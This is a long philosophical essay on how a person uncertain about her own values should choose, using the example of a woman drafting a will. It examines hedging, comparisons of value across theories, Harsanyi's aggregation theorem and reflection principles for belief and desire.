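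Voting theory has rules for such cases. The Simpson–Kramer method chooses the option whose worst defeat is smallest, which is C. MacAskill and colleagues reject it because it can respond perversely when credences change. In one of their examples, a commander becomes more confident in a view on which option D is better than option B, and the method's choice moves from D to B. This fault would be serious for someone still deliberating, because their credences keep changing.

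MacAskill and colleagues prefer the Borda rule for theories that only rank options. Under each theory, an option gains one point for every option below it and loses one for every option above it, and we average the scores by credence. Jason still hires C. For Ana, the family scores 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, the split 0 and the hospital −0.4, so the family wins. If we add a second split that differs from the first only in its higher legal fees, the order under K is family, split, costly split, hospital, and under N the family and the hospital change places. The family's score rises to 0.6 and the original split's to 1, so adding an option that nobody would choose makes the original split win. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is sensitive to how we divide up the options. Ana's 7s would have made the rule unnecessary if they are on a common scale.

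### Whether a hedge can be what Ana ideally wants

If Ana's idealised preference is for whatever she would put first after reflection, she can be certain that it is not for the split. Railton's fully informed adviser would know her verdict, and so would not recommend the split either. If Fred could take a third box that was sure to contain a smaller diamond, he might sensibly take it, but it would be odd to conclude that the smaller diamond was what he really wanted. The split looks like the same kind of precaution.

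Precautions can still be the right choice when they are certainly not the best option. In a case that MacAskill and colleagues call Susan and the Medicine, Susan has a credence of one half that a chimpanzee's welfare matters morally. Two of her options are each permissible on one view of the chimpanzee and extremely wrong on the other. The third is slightly wrong either way, and they think she should choose it. They argue that she can do so and still be conscientious, because a conscientious person never chooses what she believes to be wrong over something she believes to be right, and Susan does not know which of the other options is right.

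Their case of Rebecca is closer to Ana's, because it concerns what is good for Rebecca herself. She is equally divided between the view that a good life is one of pleasure and the view that it is one of self-realisation. She can have a decadent life, a life of secluded study, or a middle path on which she misses one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation. The middle path seems the obvious choice, though it is not the best life on either view. Ana's split is a less obvious choice, because she loses 3 points out of 10 whichever verdict is hers.

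Some philosophers deny that such doubts require anyone to hedge. Weatherson describes Bob, who could visit an art gallery on his way home. Bob knows he won't enjoy the art, and thinks it unlikely, but possible, that seeing beautiful things is good for him anyway. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake by going straight home. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the visit would take up time he could enjoy elsewhere. But if he had two equally long routes home and only one passed beautiful buildings, they think he should take that one.

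Tarsney (2017) bases his defence of hedging in *Rationality and Moral Risk* on a person's beliefs about how valuable her options are, independently of what she desires. This defence fits Ana's case if "kin come first" is a claim that could be true or false. If K and N are only preferences she might form, she has no such beliefs to hedge between, so the defence does not apply.

The strongest support for the split comes from how MacAskill and colleagues define their question. They call one option more appropriate than another if a rational and morally conscientious person with the same options and beliefs would prefer it. This is already an idealised preference, but the imagined person, who reasons better than the real one, still has her doubts, which Ana's reflection is supposed to resolve. The split is therefore what Ana would want if we corrected her reasoning and left her credences unchanged.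 Models of idealised preferences usually aim at what she would want once the question was settled, and for that purpose the split is the wrong answer, however sensible it is to sign.

### The missing exchange rate

Whether the split ranks first also depends on the common scale. If we multiply all the values under N by a positive number k, the family is still worth 6, the hospital is worth 4k, and the split is worth 4.2 + 2.8k. The family ranks first if k is below 1.8/2.8, or about 0.64, the split if k is between 0.64 and 3.5, and the hospital if k is above 3.5.

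| k | Family | Hospital | Split | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 5.6 | Family |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 7 | Split |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 12.6 | Split |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 15.4 | Hospital |

Nothing in either row fixes k. Each row's zero and unit are arbitrary, so 0, 21 and 30 would represent Ana's preferences under N as well as 0, 7 and 10 do. Pettigrew (2017), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, compares utility to temperature, where comparisons of differences survive a switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but only if we convert all the temperatures. We can change the unit for N while leaving the unit for K alone, so a comparison between a gain under K and a gain under N has no such protection. (Adding a constant to the row for N would not matter, because it would raise all three options by the same amount.)

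We could look for something that matters equally under both verdicts and use it as a common unit. Suppose a good home for Ana's dog is worth 1 under K and 2 under N, while the upkeep of her parents' grave is worth 2 under K and 1 under N. If the dog's home matters equally under both, k is 0.5 and the family wins. If the grave's upkeep matters equally under both, k is 2 and Ana should split.

MacAskill and colleagues find the same problem when they compare utilitarianism with a version of prioritarianism that takes the square root of each person's lifetime well-being. Suppose a drug would give each of two patients nine more years. We might match the theories by setting the values they assign to saving the second patient equal. If both patients are 16, the gain is 9 for a utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 for a prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. If both are 64,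 the prioritarian gain is only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals more than sixteen utilitarian units.

Not knowing k matters less in some cases than in others. Suppose each view values the life it favours at 100, the opposite life at 0, and Rebecca's middle path at 99. With equal credences, the middle path wins for any k between 1/99 and 99, so she can be confident in it without knowing how pleasure compares with self-realisation. Ana's split wins over a much narrower range, so her choice needs a more precise comparison.

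She could treat k as another uncertain quantity and average over it, but the resulting ranking depends on which unit she holds constant. Suppose she thinks k is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10. Its average is 5.05, which ranks the hospital first. But she could equally keep N's unit fixed and multiply the values under K by 10 or 0.1. That multiplier also averages 5.05, and now the family ranks first, at 30.3 against about 24 for the split and 4 for the hospital.

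There may also be no true value of k for Ana to be uncertain about. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams examines what we would have to accept to treat choices under indeterminacy as choices under ordinary uncertainty. The leading proposal is epistemicism, on which a vague matter has a sharp answer that we cannot know. Ana would have to believe that there is an exact but unknowable exchange rate between kin and need. If she does not, she could pick a value arbitrarily and stick to it, as *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* recommends, but the resulting ranking would depend as much on that arbitrary choice as on her verdicts.

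### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

A theorem that Harsanyi proved in 1955 about combining different people's preferences seems to offer a way around the problem. Suppose that a society and each of its members rank lotteries by expected utility, and that the society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. Then the society's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant. If the society also prefers one lottery to another whenever some members do and none has the opposite preference, the weights can all be positive.

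Now put Ana's verdicts in place of the people. This is natural for Peterson, who describes an undecided person as several people with different tastes, and MacAskill and colleagues draw the same parallel between social choice and moral uncertainty. If Ana's overall ranking satisfies the conditions, the value of any option a must be

V(a) = w₁u₁(a) + w₂u₂(a) + a constant,

where u₁ and u₂ are her utilities under K and N. The theorem thus gives a reason to average that does not treat a verdict as a prize in a lottery. The lotteries in it can all be ordinary urns.

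But the theorem does not show that the weights are probabilities, because Ana's choices reveal only the product of credence and scale. Suppose she is indifferent between the family and the hospital. With both rows running from 0 to 10, her weights must be equal. Equal weights fit a credence of 0.6 in K if k is 1.5, since 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, but they also fit a credence of 0.5 with k at 1, or a credence of 0.9 with k at 9. Ana may give the hospital this much weight because she thinks need is quite likely to come first, or because she thinks this is unlikely but would care enormously if it did.

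Separating Ana's credence from k takes a further assumption. If we measure her credence in some other way, for instance by treating it as a forecast of her verdict, we can divide it out and obtain k. But that works only after she has an overall ranking, and we wanted k in order to find that ranking. Ana can use the theorem to check whether a finished ranking is a weighted average of the verdicts, but not to choose which ranking to adopt.

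### Supplying a scale, or doing without one

One way to supply the scale is to treat the verdicts equally. The decision theorist Ted Lockhart proposed giving the best available option the same value under every theory, and likewise the worst. Ana's table follows this rule, since each row runs from 0 to 10. But the values then depend on which options are available. Suppose Ana could also legally leave everything to a man who once swindled her son. This is worth −30 under K and 0 under N, like any other bequest that ignores need. To fit K back between 0 and 10, we add 30 to each value and divide by 4, which gives the family 10, the split 9.25 and the hospital 7.5. The expected values are now 6 for the family, 8.35 for the split and 8.5 for the hospital. Adding an option that Ana would never choose has therefore moved the hospital to first place.

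MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance of the values (how widely they spread around their average), arguing that only this gives each theory an equal say. Ana's rows contain the same three numbers, so this also sets k at 1 for her original choice. But equality is justified among voters because they may have a complaint if their views count for less, and nobody has a complaint if N counts for less than K. An equal say may be a reasonable convention where no comparison is possible, but it would hide the fact, if it is one, that Ana would care far more about her will if kin came first.

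In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) proposes asking her directly. He objects that maximising expected choiceworthiness excludes theories without suitable numbers, such as the Ten Commandments, needs comparisons that the theories do not supply, and lets an improbable theory with huge stakes outweigh the rest. In his example, a lottery winner has a credence of 0.6 in a view that scores giving to his family at 60 and giving to a malaria charity at 40, and a credence of 0.4 in a view that scores them at 10 and 1,000. The expected choiceworthiness of giving to the charity is 424, compared with 40 for giving to his family.

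Makins replaces these numbers with how much the winner himself would want each option if he supposed that a given theory was true. If his desire to help the charity were only 30 when he supposed that the impartial view was true, and the other numbers stayed the same, helping his family would score 40 and helping the charity 36. These desires all belong to one person, so they are already on one scale.

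Richard Bradley denies that desires under different suppositions are comparable, because a supposition is a standpoint from which someone evaluates things, not part of what she evaluates. Makins replies that we easily compare beliefs across suppositions. We can ask whether rain in London, given rain in Leeds, is more likely than tuberculosis, given a positive test. But degrees of belief all lie between 0 and 1, whereas desires have no natural limits, so the analogy doesn't show that we can compare desires across suppositions as securely as beliefs.

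Even if Ana can make the comparison, relying on it creates a problem for a model of idealised preferences. Makins wants a theory of instrumental rationality, so he allows people to compromise between morality and self-interest as they please. Ana's desires before reflection set the scale. If she is now too frightened of her son to imagine caring much about the hospital, k will be too low, and her present fear will influence what is supposed to be her considered view.

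In *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, Horton and Ross propose that an option is permissible if it maximises expected utility relative to some permissible set of preferences, rather than looking for a single scale. They object that the dominant views demand too much, leave no room for acts that go beyond duty, and cannot handle credence in a theory that is itself indeterminate. Horton says in a talk that their view avoids comparisons of value between theories, and describes a permissible option as one that someone with permissible preferences could rationally choose.

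How much this settles for Ana depends on which preferences are permissible. If she may use any positive k, all three of her options are permissible, since each is best for some k. The rule would still exclude a badly drafted split worth only 4 under both verdicts, because either the family or the hospital beats it whatever k is. This is a plausible account of what Ana may sign without being irrational. But it would give her lawyer a single ranking to carry out in her name only if the permissible values of k all fell within one band, such as the band from 0.64 to 3.5, where the split comes first.

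## When present preferences should follow expected verdicts

The averaging rule values each of Ana's options at what she expects it to be worth to her once she reaches a verdict. Under this rule, opinions she does not yet hold determine what she should prefer now. Whether this is reasonable depends on a reflection principle, a rule that ties a person's present beliefs or valuations to those she expects to hold later or under better conditions.

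### Trusting one's later beliefs

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the original principle, for beliefs, in 1984. If Cr₀ gives a person's credences now and Cr₁ gives her credences at some later time, then for any proposition A and any number r,

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r.

On the supposition that she will later believe A to degree r, a person should believe A to degree r now. Her present credence should therefore equal the average of the credences she might later have, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. In Pettigrew's example, someone who thinks it equally likely that tomorrow she will be 60 or 70 per cent confident of rain on Saturday should be 65 per cent confident today.

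Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person considers fair but that together guarantee her a loss. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, gives the general recipe, which we can apply to Ana. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that by next week she will be 80 per cent confident that her son will stay in the country. Supposing that this happens, however, her present credence that he will stay is only 0.6. A bookmaker can then offer her three bets:

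1. Today he buys a ticket from her for $60, which pays him $100 if the son stays. If her confidence does not rise to 80 per cent, they cancel the ticket and she returns the $60.
2. Also today, he bets her $10 at even odds that her confidence will not rise to 80 per cent.
3. If it does rise, he sells her an identical ticket for $80.

Ana loses $10 whether or not her confidence rises. If it does not, he wins $10 on the second bet. If it does, the two tickets cancel out, so he makes $20 on them but loses $10 on the second bet.

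But people should not always trust their later beliefs. Briggs describes David Christensen's example of a drug that makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Knowing that you will take it is no reason to believe now that you can fly. Foreseen drunkenness raises the same problem, and so does forgetting. In William Talbott's example, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget tonight's dinner, remembering only that you have spaghetti one night in ten. Your later credence that you ate spaghetti tonight will be 0.1, even though you can now see it on your plate. Van Fraassen (1995) remarked that most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would derange him. He no longer relied on Dutch books in his reply.

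The bookmaker can still make money from people in these situations, but Briggs argues that this does not show that their beliefs are incoherent. Someone who believes both a claim and its negation is incoherent, because the two cannot both be true, but someone who believes that she holds such a pair of beliefs may be right about herself. Briggs calls this second condition self-doubt, and holds that the Dutch book against people who violate van Fraassen's principle reveals only self-doubt. Ana could win money on the first two bets alone. She is certain to lose only because her change of confidence would lead her to buy back the ticket. She should keep her suspicion that her confidence will rise further than the evidence justifies if she has good grounds for it.

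Briggs therefore limits the principle to people who are certain that they will receive true evidence and respond to it as they now think they should. Everyone else needs a correction:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D,

where D is the amount by which the person expects r to exceed what her evidence will support. Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, and you know that he will convince you completely whatever he says. If he says heads, he either knows it or has an even chance of having guessed correctly, so the probability of heads is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. You will be certain of heads, so D is 0.05.

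### From belief to desire

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, applies the same idea to desires. If Des₁(X) is how desirable X is to a person now and Des₂(X) is how desirable it will be to her later, then

Des₁(X) = E₁[Des₂(X)],

where E₁ is the average by her present credences. He requires only that some permissible choice of scales makes the equation true, because it may not make sense to compare strengths of desire across time.

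Arntzenius's main illustration is a breakfast order. You will get orange juice the day after tomorrow unless you change the order, and today you would pay 10 cents to change it to coffee. But you know that tomorrow you would pay 10 cents to change it back. A seller could take 20 cents from you and still bring you the juice. You might foresee this and refuse the first exchange, but Arntzenius still finds such desires deeply worrying. The principle allows foreseeable changes of taste. As a note in *No Regrets* explains, you may like bananas better today and know that you will like oranges better tomorrow. But the principle forbids preferring now to receive a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning you will prefer to receive an orange.

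Arntzenius needs only a weaker principle, that acquiring evidence should not by itself produce a violation. If a friend started with the same credences and utilities as you, and has since learned something he may not tell you but can use to advise you how to act, surely you should take his advice. Your later self is in this friend's position if she differs from you only in having more information. Railton's A+ is a similar adviser, since he too reports only what the actual person should want. But the argument relies on the friend having your utilities, so it gives you no reason to follow an adviser whose basic values have changed.

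*Desire Reflection*, a blog post, gives a counterexample even to the weaker principle. Mary can pay $1 for a lottery ticket with a 50 per cent chance of winning $1,000. Because of an administrative error, she also has a 0.0001 chance of winning without a ticket. Later, when she has forgotten whether she bought one, she learns whether she has won. If she has, she will hope that she won without paying, and if she has not, she will hope that she saved the dollar. Either way, she will wish that she had not bought a ticket, yet she is right to buy one. The post rejects the averaging formula and keeps a conditional one. Supposing that Mary will later desire something to a certain degree, as a rational response to evidence, she should already desire it to that degree.

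The two formulas differ for Mary because buying a ticket changes how likely she is to learn that she has won. For chancy outcomes, Arntzenius considers only information that a person could get before acting, which would exclude Mary's. Ana, however, reflects before she signs a will. As long as her choice of will has no bearing on the verdict she would reach, both formulas give the same values for her options.

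### Refining the options

In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) apply a reflection principle to people who have not yet worked out what they value about an option. They start from I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that, under broad conditions, free evidence about the world cannot lower a rational person's expected utility. They prove a similar result for thinking about one's values.

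In the paper's example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. At first they see only a choice between dividing it and fighting over it. On reflection, they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so dividing the orange that way is better for both than they had expected.

In the model, a person takes an act A and distinguishes two ways of carrying it out, B₁ and B₂, that she had not considered before. Let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities she would assign to them after careful thought, and let q be the probability, given A, that it would happen in the first way. She does not yet know these three numbers, but she has credences about them. The refinement reflection principle requires that

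U₀(A) = E[q u₁ + (1 − q) u₂].

An option's present value must therefore equal its expected value after more careful consideration. Ana would violate this principle if she valued the split at 7 but expected to value it at only 5 after going through the details.

Suppose the draft of her will only tells her executor to divide the estate between the family and the hospital. She thinks he is equally likely to give the house to the family and the shares to the hospital, or the other way round. She has not considered which division she would prefer. She expects that after careful thought she would value one at 9 and the other at 5, but she has no idea which. The vague instruction is then worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = 7. After thinking about it, she can specify the better division, which is worth 9.

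London and Mohseni prove that refining the option a person currently ranks highest always has positive expected value. The larger of u₁ and u₂ is never less than a weighted average of the two, and it is greater whenever they differ. By the reflection principle, the expected weighted average equals the option's present value. So if there is any chance that u₁ and u₂ differ, the person should expect to do better by refining the option and choosing the better version.

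The result holds only if the person satisfies the reflection principle and thinks it possible that the two versions differ in value, neither version has a probability of zero, and refining costs nothing. For refinements that each have a fixed cost, London and Mohseni prove that she should continue until the expected gain from the next one falls below that cost, provided that the gains keep shrinking towards zero. Their model excludes experiences that transform someone's preferences and covers only a more precise understanding of commitments she already has.

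Their framework assigns probabilities to a person's own acts, which Levi and Spohn would reject. Including an executor in the example avoids this difficulty, because Ana's q is a credence about what he would do. If she were going to divide the estate herself, q would be an option credence.

The paper also considers someone whose values conflict and who has no way to weigh them. If she thinks there is some chance that a refined option would be best by both values, she may find one and no longer need to weigh them. Perhaps Ana's family wants only the house, and the hospital can use only the shares. A will that leaves the house to her family and the shares to the hospital would then be best by both values. The theorem guarantees only that the probability of finding such an option is above zero, which may be little comfort to her.

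### The value of waiting

London and Mohseni's gain comes from finding a better version of an option. Ana can also gain by finding out which verdict is hers, because she can then choose the option that suits it. The expected value of this information is

E[maxₐ uᵥ(a)] − maxₐ E[uᵥ(a)],

where uᵥ(a) is the value of option a under verdict v. If she chooses now, the best she can do is the split, worth 7. If she completes her reflection first, she can choose the heir she then puts first, which is worth 10 under either verdict. Waiting is therefore worth 10 − 7 = 3. That figure depends on the common scale, but waiting would be worth something at any positive exchange rate, since none of the three options is best under both verdicts.

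Reflection is worth the full 3 points only if it is complete and free. Suppose that Ana has only a week, after which her credence in K will be either 0.8 or 0.4, with equal probability. The average is still 0.6, as van Fraassen's principle requires. At 0.8 she would choose the family, worth 8, and at 0.4 she would choose the split, worth 7, so the week is worth half a point. If the week could only move her credence to 0.65 or 0.55, it would be worth nothing, because the split is best for any credence between 0.3 and 0.7.

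This is a reason to be careful about stopping when thinking no longer seems to help. Suppose a first week would move Ana's credence to 0.7 or 0.5, and a second would raise or lower it by 0.2. The first week has no value by itself, because the split would still be at least as good as her other options. But if she reaches 0.7, the second week could take her to 0.9, where the family is worth 9. The two weeks together are worth half a point. The gains do not shrink steadily, so London and Mohseni's stopping rule does not apply.

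Waiting also has risks. If Ana has a one-in-ten chance of dying within the month, and the law would give everything to her family if she left no will, waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. Signing the split today and replacing it after she has reflected is worth slightly more, 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 7 = 9.7, because the split would apply if she died before deciding.

If Ana refined her options, settling the verdict would be less valuable. If the more detailed split is worth 9 points whether kin or need comes first, further reflection can add at most 1 point. She might reasonably spend an afternoon on the house and the shares before spending a month on whether kin or need comes first.

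### Why a forecast can count

If Ana should value her options now at their expected value after reflection, she needs a credence for each verdict she might reach. These credences are predictions, so the principle supports the version of the deliberative reading in which the 0.6 is a prediction.

Letting present preferences follow expected verdicts also gives forecasts more authority than some philosophers of action allow. Suppose Ana raises her forecast of K to 0.9 after her sister remarks that Ana always sides with the family. Leaving everything to the family then has an expected value of 9, while the split still has an expected value of 7. So if Ana had to sign today, she should leave everything to the family. Hampshire would object that her sister has given her no reason to do so.

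*Desire Reflection* gives the best answer to this worry. Suppose you know that tomorrow you will learn something that makes you desperate to travel to Hamilton next weekend. You should already want to go, even though you do not know why, because evidence that there is evidence for a claim is itself evidence for it. If Ana's reflection responds to good reasons, a forecast that it will end in K is indirect evidence that the reasons for K are good. The forecast is not such evidence if her sister bases it only on having noticed that Ana gives in to her relatives.

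At a credence of 0.99 in K, waiting is worth only a tenth of a point by the formula, so Ana could sign almost at once. That is sensible if she only wants the money to go to the right place. But if she also wants to understand why it should go there, the formula leaves out part of what reflection would give her.

### Reflection that corrupts

Suppose undistorted reflection would lead Ana to K with probability 0.6 and to N with probability 0.4, but she will do her thinking during the guilty weekend with her son. If guilt would overturn half of the verdicts for the hospital, the probability that she will conclude K is 0.8. Her present credence should stay at 0.6, because Briggs's correction requires her to subtract the 0.2 that she attributes to guilt.

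Taking the weekend to reflect may still be worthwhile. If she acts on whatever she concludes, she will choose correctly whenever the undistorted verdict is K and half the time when it is N, so the expected value is 6 + 2 = 8, which is still better than signing the split now. Reflecting under pressure is worse than not reflecting only if guilt would overturn more than three quarters of the verdicts for the hospital.

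But the correction assumes that Ana can tell distortion from insight before she starts, which can be hard. Briggs describes a university whose professors believe what they find it good to believe. An agnostic expects that studying there would make her 90 per cent confident that God exists. She could see the course as a threat to her standards of evidence, as training in a kind of evidence she used to miss, or as a mixture of the two. Van Fraassen's principle applies to her only if she sees it purely as training. Ana faces a similar choice about the weekend if she suspects that her guilt comes partly from recognising what she owes her son.

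### Reflection that changes values

Sometimes later values differ from present ones without being distorted or better informed. A commenter on *Desire Reflection* asked about a runner who faces high hurdles today and will face low ones tomorrow. Tomorrow he will have excellent evidence that the hurdles are easy to clear, but he should not believe today that they are. The post's author agreed that the principle makes no sense for claims whose truth may change in the meantime. "The family comes first for me" may be such a claim. If reflection would turn Ana into someone who puts family first, the claim could be true afterwards without being true now.

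Pettigrew examines a view that would remove the problem. An objectivist holds that a person's values are her beliefs about what is objectively valuable, so any change in her values is a change of belief. In Pettigrew's example, Effie is 20 and thinking of joining the army. She thinks a soldier's life is equally likely to be objectively worth 9 or 1, so enlisting is now worth 5 to her. By 30 she expects to be 90 per cent confident of one answer or the other. Enlisting will then be worth either 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 or 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. The average is 5, so her present values and her expected future values give the same result.

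Pettigrew proves that this holds generally if a person satisfies van Fraassen's principle and thinks that what is objectively valuable has no bearing on the state of the world. But people often know how their values will change. Suppose Fernando can make a binding arrangement to give 10 per cent of his pension to effective charities. He wants to do this now, but knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Van Fraassen's principle requires him to adopt the later view immediately. Pettigrew thinks that, intuitively, Fernando should decide by his present view, just as someone who has eaten magic mushrooms and expects to believe that he is floating in space should not believe it yet.

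The comparison with mushrooms is a little misleading, because Fernando might think that age will teach him what his children need, which would give him some reason to defer. Another of Pettigrew's examples is harder to explain as learning. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will love that particular child so much that she would not exchange it for the healthy one she could have had. Her later approval is almost certain, but it would result from the choice itself and seems a very weak reason to make it.

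Pettigrew also doubts that reflection can improve values that are already consistent, since it is unclear whether we should judge the improvement by the old values or the new ones. If this is right, calling a verdict "idealised" does not explain why the present person should follow it. Pettigrew's own solution is to take a weighted average of the utilities of a person's past, present and future selves. On this approach, a weight of 0.6 on kin would be the influence Ana gives to the selves who put family first, rather than a credence. She might use it even if she were certain how her values would develop.

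### Concepts a person does not have yet

Ana's table has two rows because she can think of two verdicts. Reflection might lead her to a third that she cannot now describe. London and Mohseni partly allow for this, because the distinctions in their model are ones the person has not yet considered, and she needs credences only about the resulting numbers. They treat options that nobody has thought of as refinements of a catch-all act. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson propose a reflection principle for such cases: a person's present credence should equal the credence she expects to have after becoming aware of new possibilities.

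If we give an unknown verdict a credence of 0.1 and reduce the credences in the other two to 0.54 and 0.36, the split is worth 6.3 plus a tenth of its value under the unknown verdict, and the family is worth 5.4 plus a tenth of its value under that verdict. The family overtakes the split only if its value under the unknown verdict is more than 9 points higher. That looks unlikely on a scale from 0 to 10, but Ana has no grounds for assuming that a view she cannot describe would fit that scale.

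Ana might reply that she has no reason to expect the unknown verdict to favour one option over another, so she can keep her present values. Briggs notes that people may obey van Fraassen's principle for this sort of reason, when they think they are as likely to overestimate their evidence as to underestimate it. They then obey it because they do not know how they will go wrong, not because they trust their later judgement. Such ignorance gives Ana little reason to trust a forecast that involves concepts she does not have.

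Clifton (2025), in *Whose expected value?*, proposes deferring to an ideal version of oneself instead of a future one. On his principle of Ideal Reflection, a person should assign X a higher expected value than Y if and only if she expects that her ideal self would do so. The ideal self has the same evidence as she does but reasons far better and considers vastly more hypotheses. This definition excludes the influence of drugs, forgetting and guilt. It also makes the verdict hypothetical, so Ana could not learn it merely by waiting.

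Clifton introduces the principle to explain how effective altruists can speak of "the" expected value of a project as though it were an objective fact. The principle concerns estimates of quantities such as total welfare, so applying it to Ana's values also requires assuming that her ideal self still shares her basic concerns. One reader commented that people cannot learn what they value from the principle alone. Clifton finds the principle plausible but suspects that anyone who applied it consistently would become much less certain about what to do, because an ideal reasoner might think in entirely different terms. He also points out that we can specify the ideal only by describing a process of reflection, and that probably no single process is privileged. Until Ana chooses a process, she has no single ideal self whose opinion she can forecast.

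## When reflection has no single outcome

Ana's table is based on the assumption that reflection would lead her to one definite verdict, K or N, and that she just doesn't know which. If two equally careful courses of reflection would lead her to opposite verdicts, "what Ana would want on reflection" does not refer to a single thing, and it is unclear what her 0.6 could be a probability of.

### How careful reflection can end in two places

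Suppose, as before, that the probability of K is 0.7 if Ana starts with her son's letters and 0.5 if she starts by visiting the hospital. Both orders give her the same information and time, so describing the reflection procedure only by its information and time doesn't determine which probability to use. We could add that a fair coin decides the order, which makes the probability 0.6. But that is just another procedure, and nothing makes it more ideal than starting with the letters.

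Earlier answers can also constrain later ones. *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* gives a simple model in which someone classifies 99 patches of colour that run from almost clearly red to almost clearly not red. There are 100 places to draw the line. Each answer rules out the lines that conflict with it, and the next answer depends on a random choice among the rest. If we ask her about patch 97 alone, she will call it red with a probability of 3/100. If she started at the red end and has called the first 96 patches red, the probability is 3/4, because four lines remain and three of them make the patch red. If she started at the other end and has called every patch down to the fourth not red, the probability that she will call the third not red is also 3/4.

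Ana's lawyer could put a similar series of cases to her, beginning with a destitute family and a rich hospital and ending with the reverse. She would probably feel some pressure to go on as she had begun. But in the model, which end she starts from does not change the overall odds of drawing the line in any given place, since she may change her answer at any patch. The model explains why an early answer matters, but not why one order would favour K. It also predicts that people will stick to their earlier answers, whereas Williams notes that people who switch to "not red" often go back and reclassify the last few patches.

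A deeper difficulty is that full information and faultless reasoning may not lead to a single idealised version of a person. Ana wants to do right by her son, relieve suffering and be fair. No will fully satisfies all of these wishes, and there may be several coherent ways to give some of them up. Information removes some wants, as it removed Fred's wish for box A, but it also creates wants for things a person had never heard of. With all the facts and no mistakes in her reasoning, Ana might come to care about little except her grandchildren, or she might discover a passion for medical research.

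One adviser may not be able to survey both of these lives and compare them. The philosopher Connie Rosati raised doubts about such a unified point of view in 1995. The adviser would have to take in the two lives in some order, and knowing the first might change how the second struck her. Even if she could compare them, she might find neither life better. If no single adviser can make the comparison, Ana has two advisers who disagree.

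Ana could follow the ideal self who most resembles her as she is now, which would make the advice less alien to her. But resemblance might mean keeping as many of her present desires as possible, or the strongest, or those she has had longest, and each measure could pick out a different self. It is also odd to use her present desires to choose between ideal selves, since idealisation was supposed to correct those desires.

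The ideal selves could vote instead, which would probably rule out the more extreme ones. Ana would then have to know all of them and count their votes to find out what she should want. Selves who agreed on a will might also have incompatible reasons for it, and she could reasonably wonder why the result should motivate her.

Or the actual Ana could choose which of her ideal selves to trust. Although she is the confused person who needed correcting, she cannot choose one whose advice rests on a factual mistake, because every candidate has already met the standards of information and coherence. She might still choose for a bad reason, such as fear of her son. The proposal also gives a single answer only if there is a fact about whom she would choose. If there is, her lawyer can try to forecast her choice, and the remaining uncertainty is ordinary uncertainty about a verdict.

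### Unknown, chancy and indeterminate verdicts

An example from *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* shows why it matters what kind of uncertainty this is. In a thought experiment by Peter van Inwagen, a man named Alpha enters a machine called the Cabinet, and someone whom we name Omega comes out. Alpha cares only about himself. Before he enters, a broker offers him an investment that costs him the money for a last party but will make Omega rich. The values to Alpha are:

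| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is not Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Refuse | 10 | −90 |

Suppose the machine has an even chance of leaving Alpha unharmed, and otherwise destroys him and builds someone else. Investing then has an expected value of 0 and refusing has an expected value of −40, so he should invest. On another setting, the machine alters Alpha so much that it is indeterminate whether Omega, the person who comes out, is the same person. The value of each outcome is unchanged, but neither possibility can be assigned a probability. Alpha may know exactly what will happen to every particle in his body, and there is no further fact for him to be ignorant of.

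Ana's verdict could be unsettled in either of these ways, or it could be settled but unknown. Suppose the reflection procedure specifies every step, and each step follows from the one before. Starting from Ana as she is today, the procedure then leads to one verdict, which is as fixed as the thousandth digit of π. Her 0.6 is a credence, and someone who understood her well enough could replace it with 1 or 0. The deliberative reading fits this case if we take the 0.6 as a forecast. The averaging rule and the formula for the value of waiting both assume a case like this.

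The outcome of reflection may depend on chance. Suppose that whether Ana begins with the letters or with the hospital depends on whether a radioactive atom decays. She has a 0.6 chance of beginning with the letters, in which case she would conclude K. Otherwise she would conclude N. Until her starting point is settled, nobody can give a better probability for K than 0.6, however well they know her. Yudkowsky's term "spread", for the unpredictability of a volition, can cover this case as well as plain ignorance. When he describes future selves with an 80 per cent probability of valuing cheesecake, that figure might reflect a real chance or only our lack of knowledge about them.

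The prospective reading fits the chancy case because the 0.6 is an objective probability of an event, although the event now happens inside the reflection. If Ana carries out the reflection, everyone will eventually see how it ended. If she doesn't, there may be no fact about what the atom would have done, and even an adviser who knew everything could report only a chance of 0.6 for kin and 0.4 for need.

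Chance also changes what Ana can gain by waiting. By the earlier formula, completing her reflection gains her 3 points. A pill that made her put kin first with probability 0.6, and need first otherwise, would gain her the same 3 points. She would be equally satisfied with her will afterwards, but would have learned nothing. The 3 points are a real gain only if she is content to let a verdict that depends partly on luck determine what is good for her.

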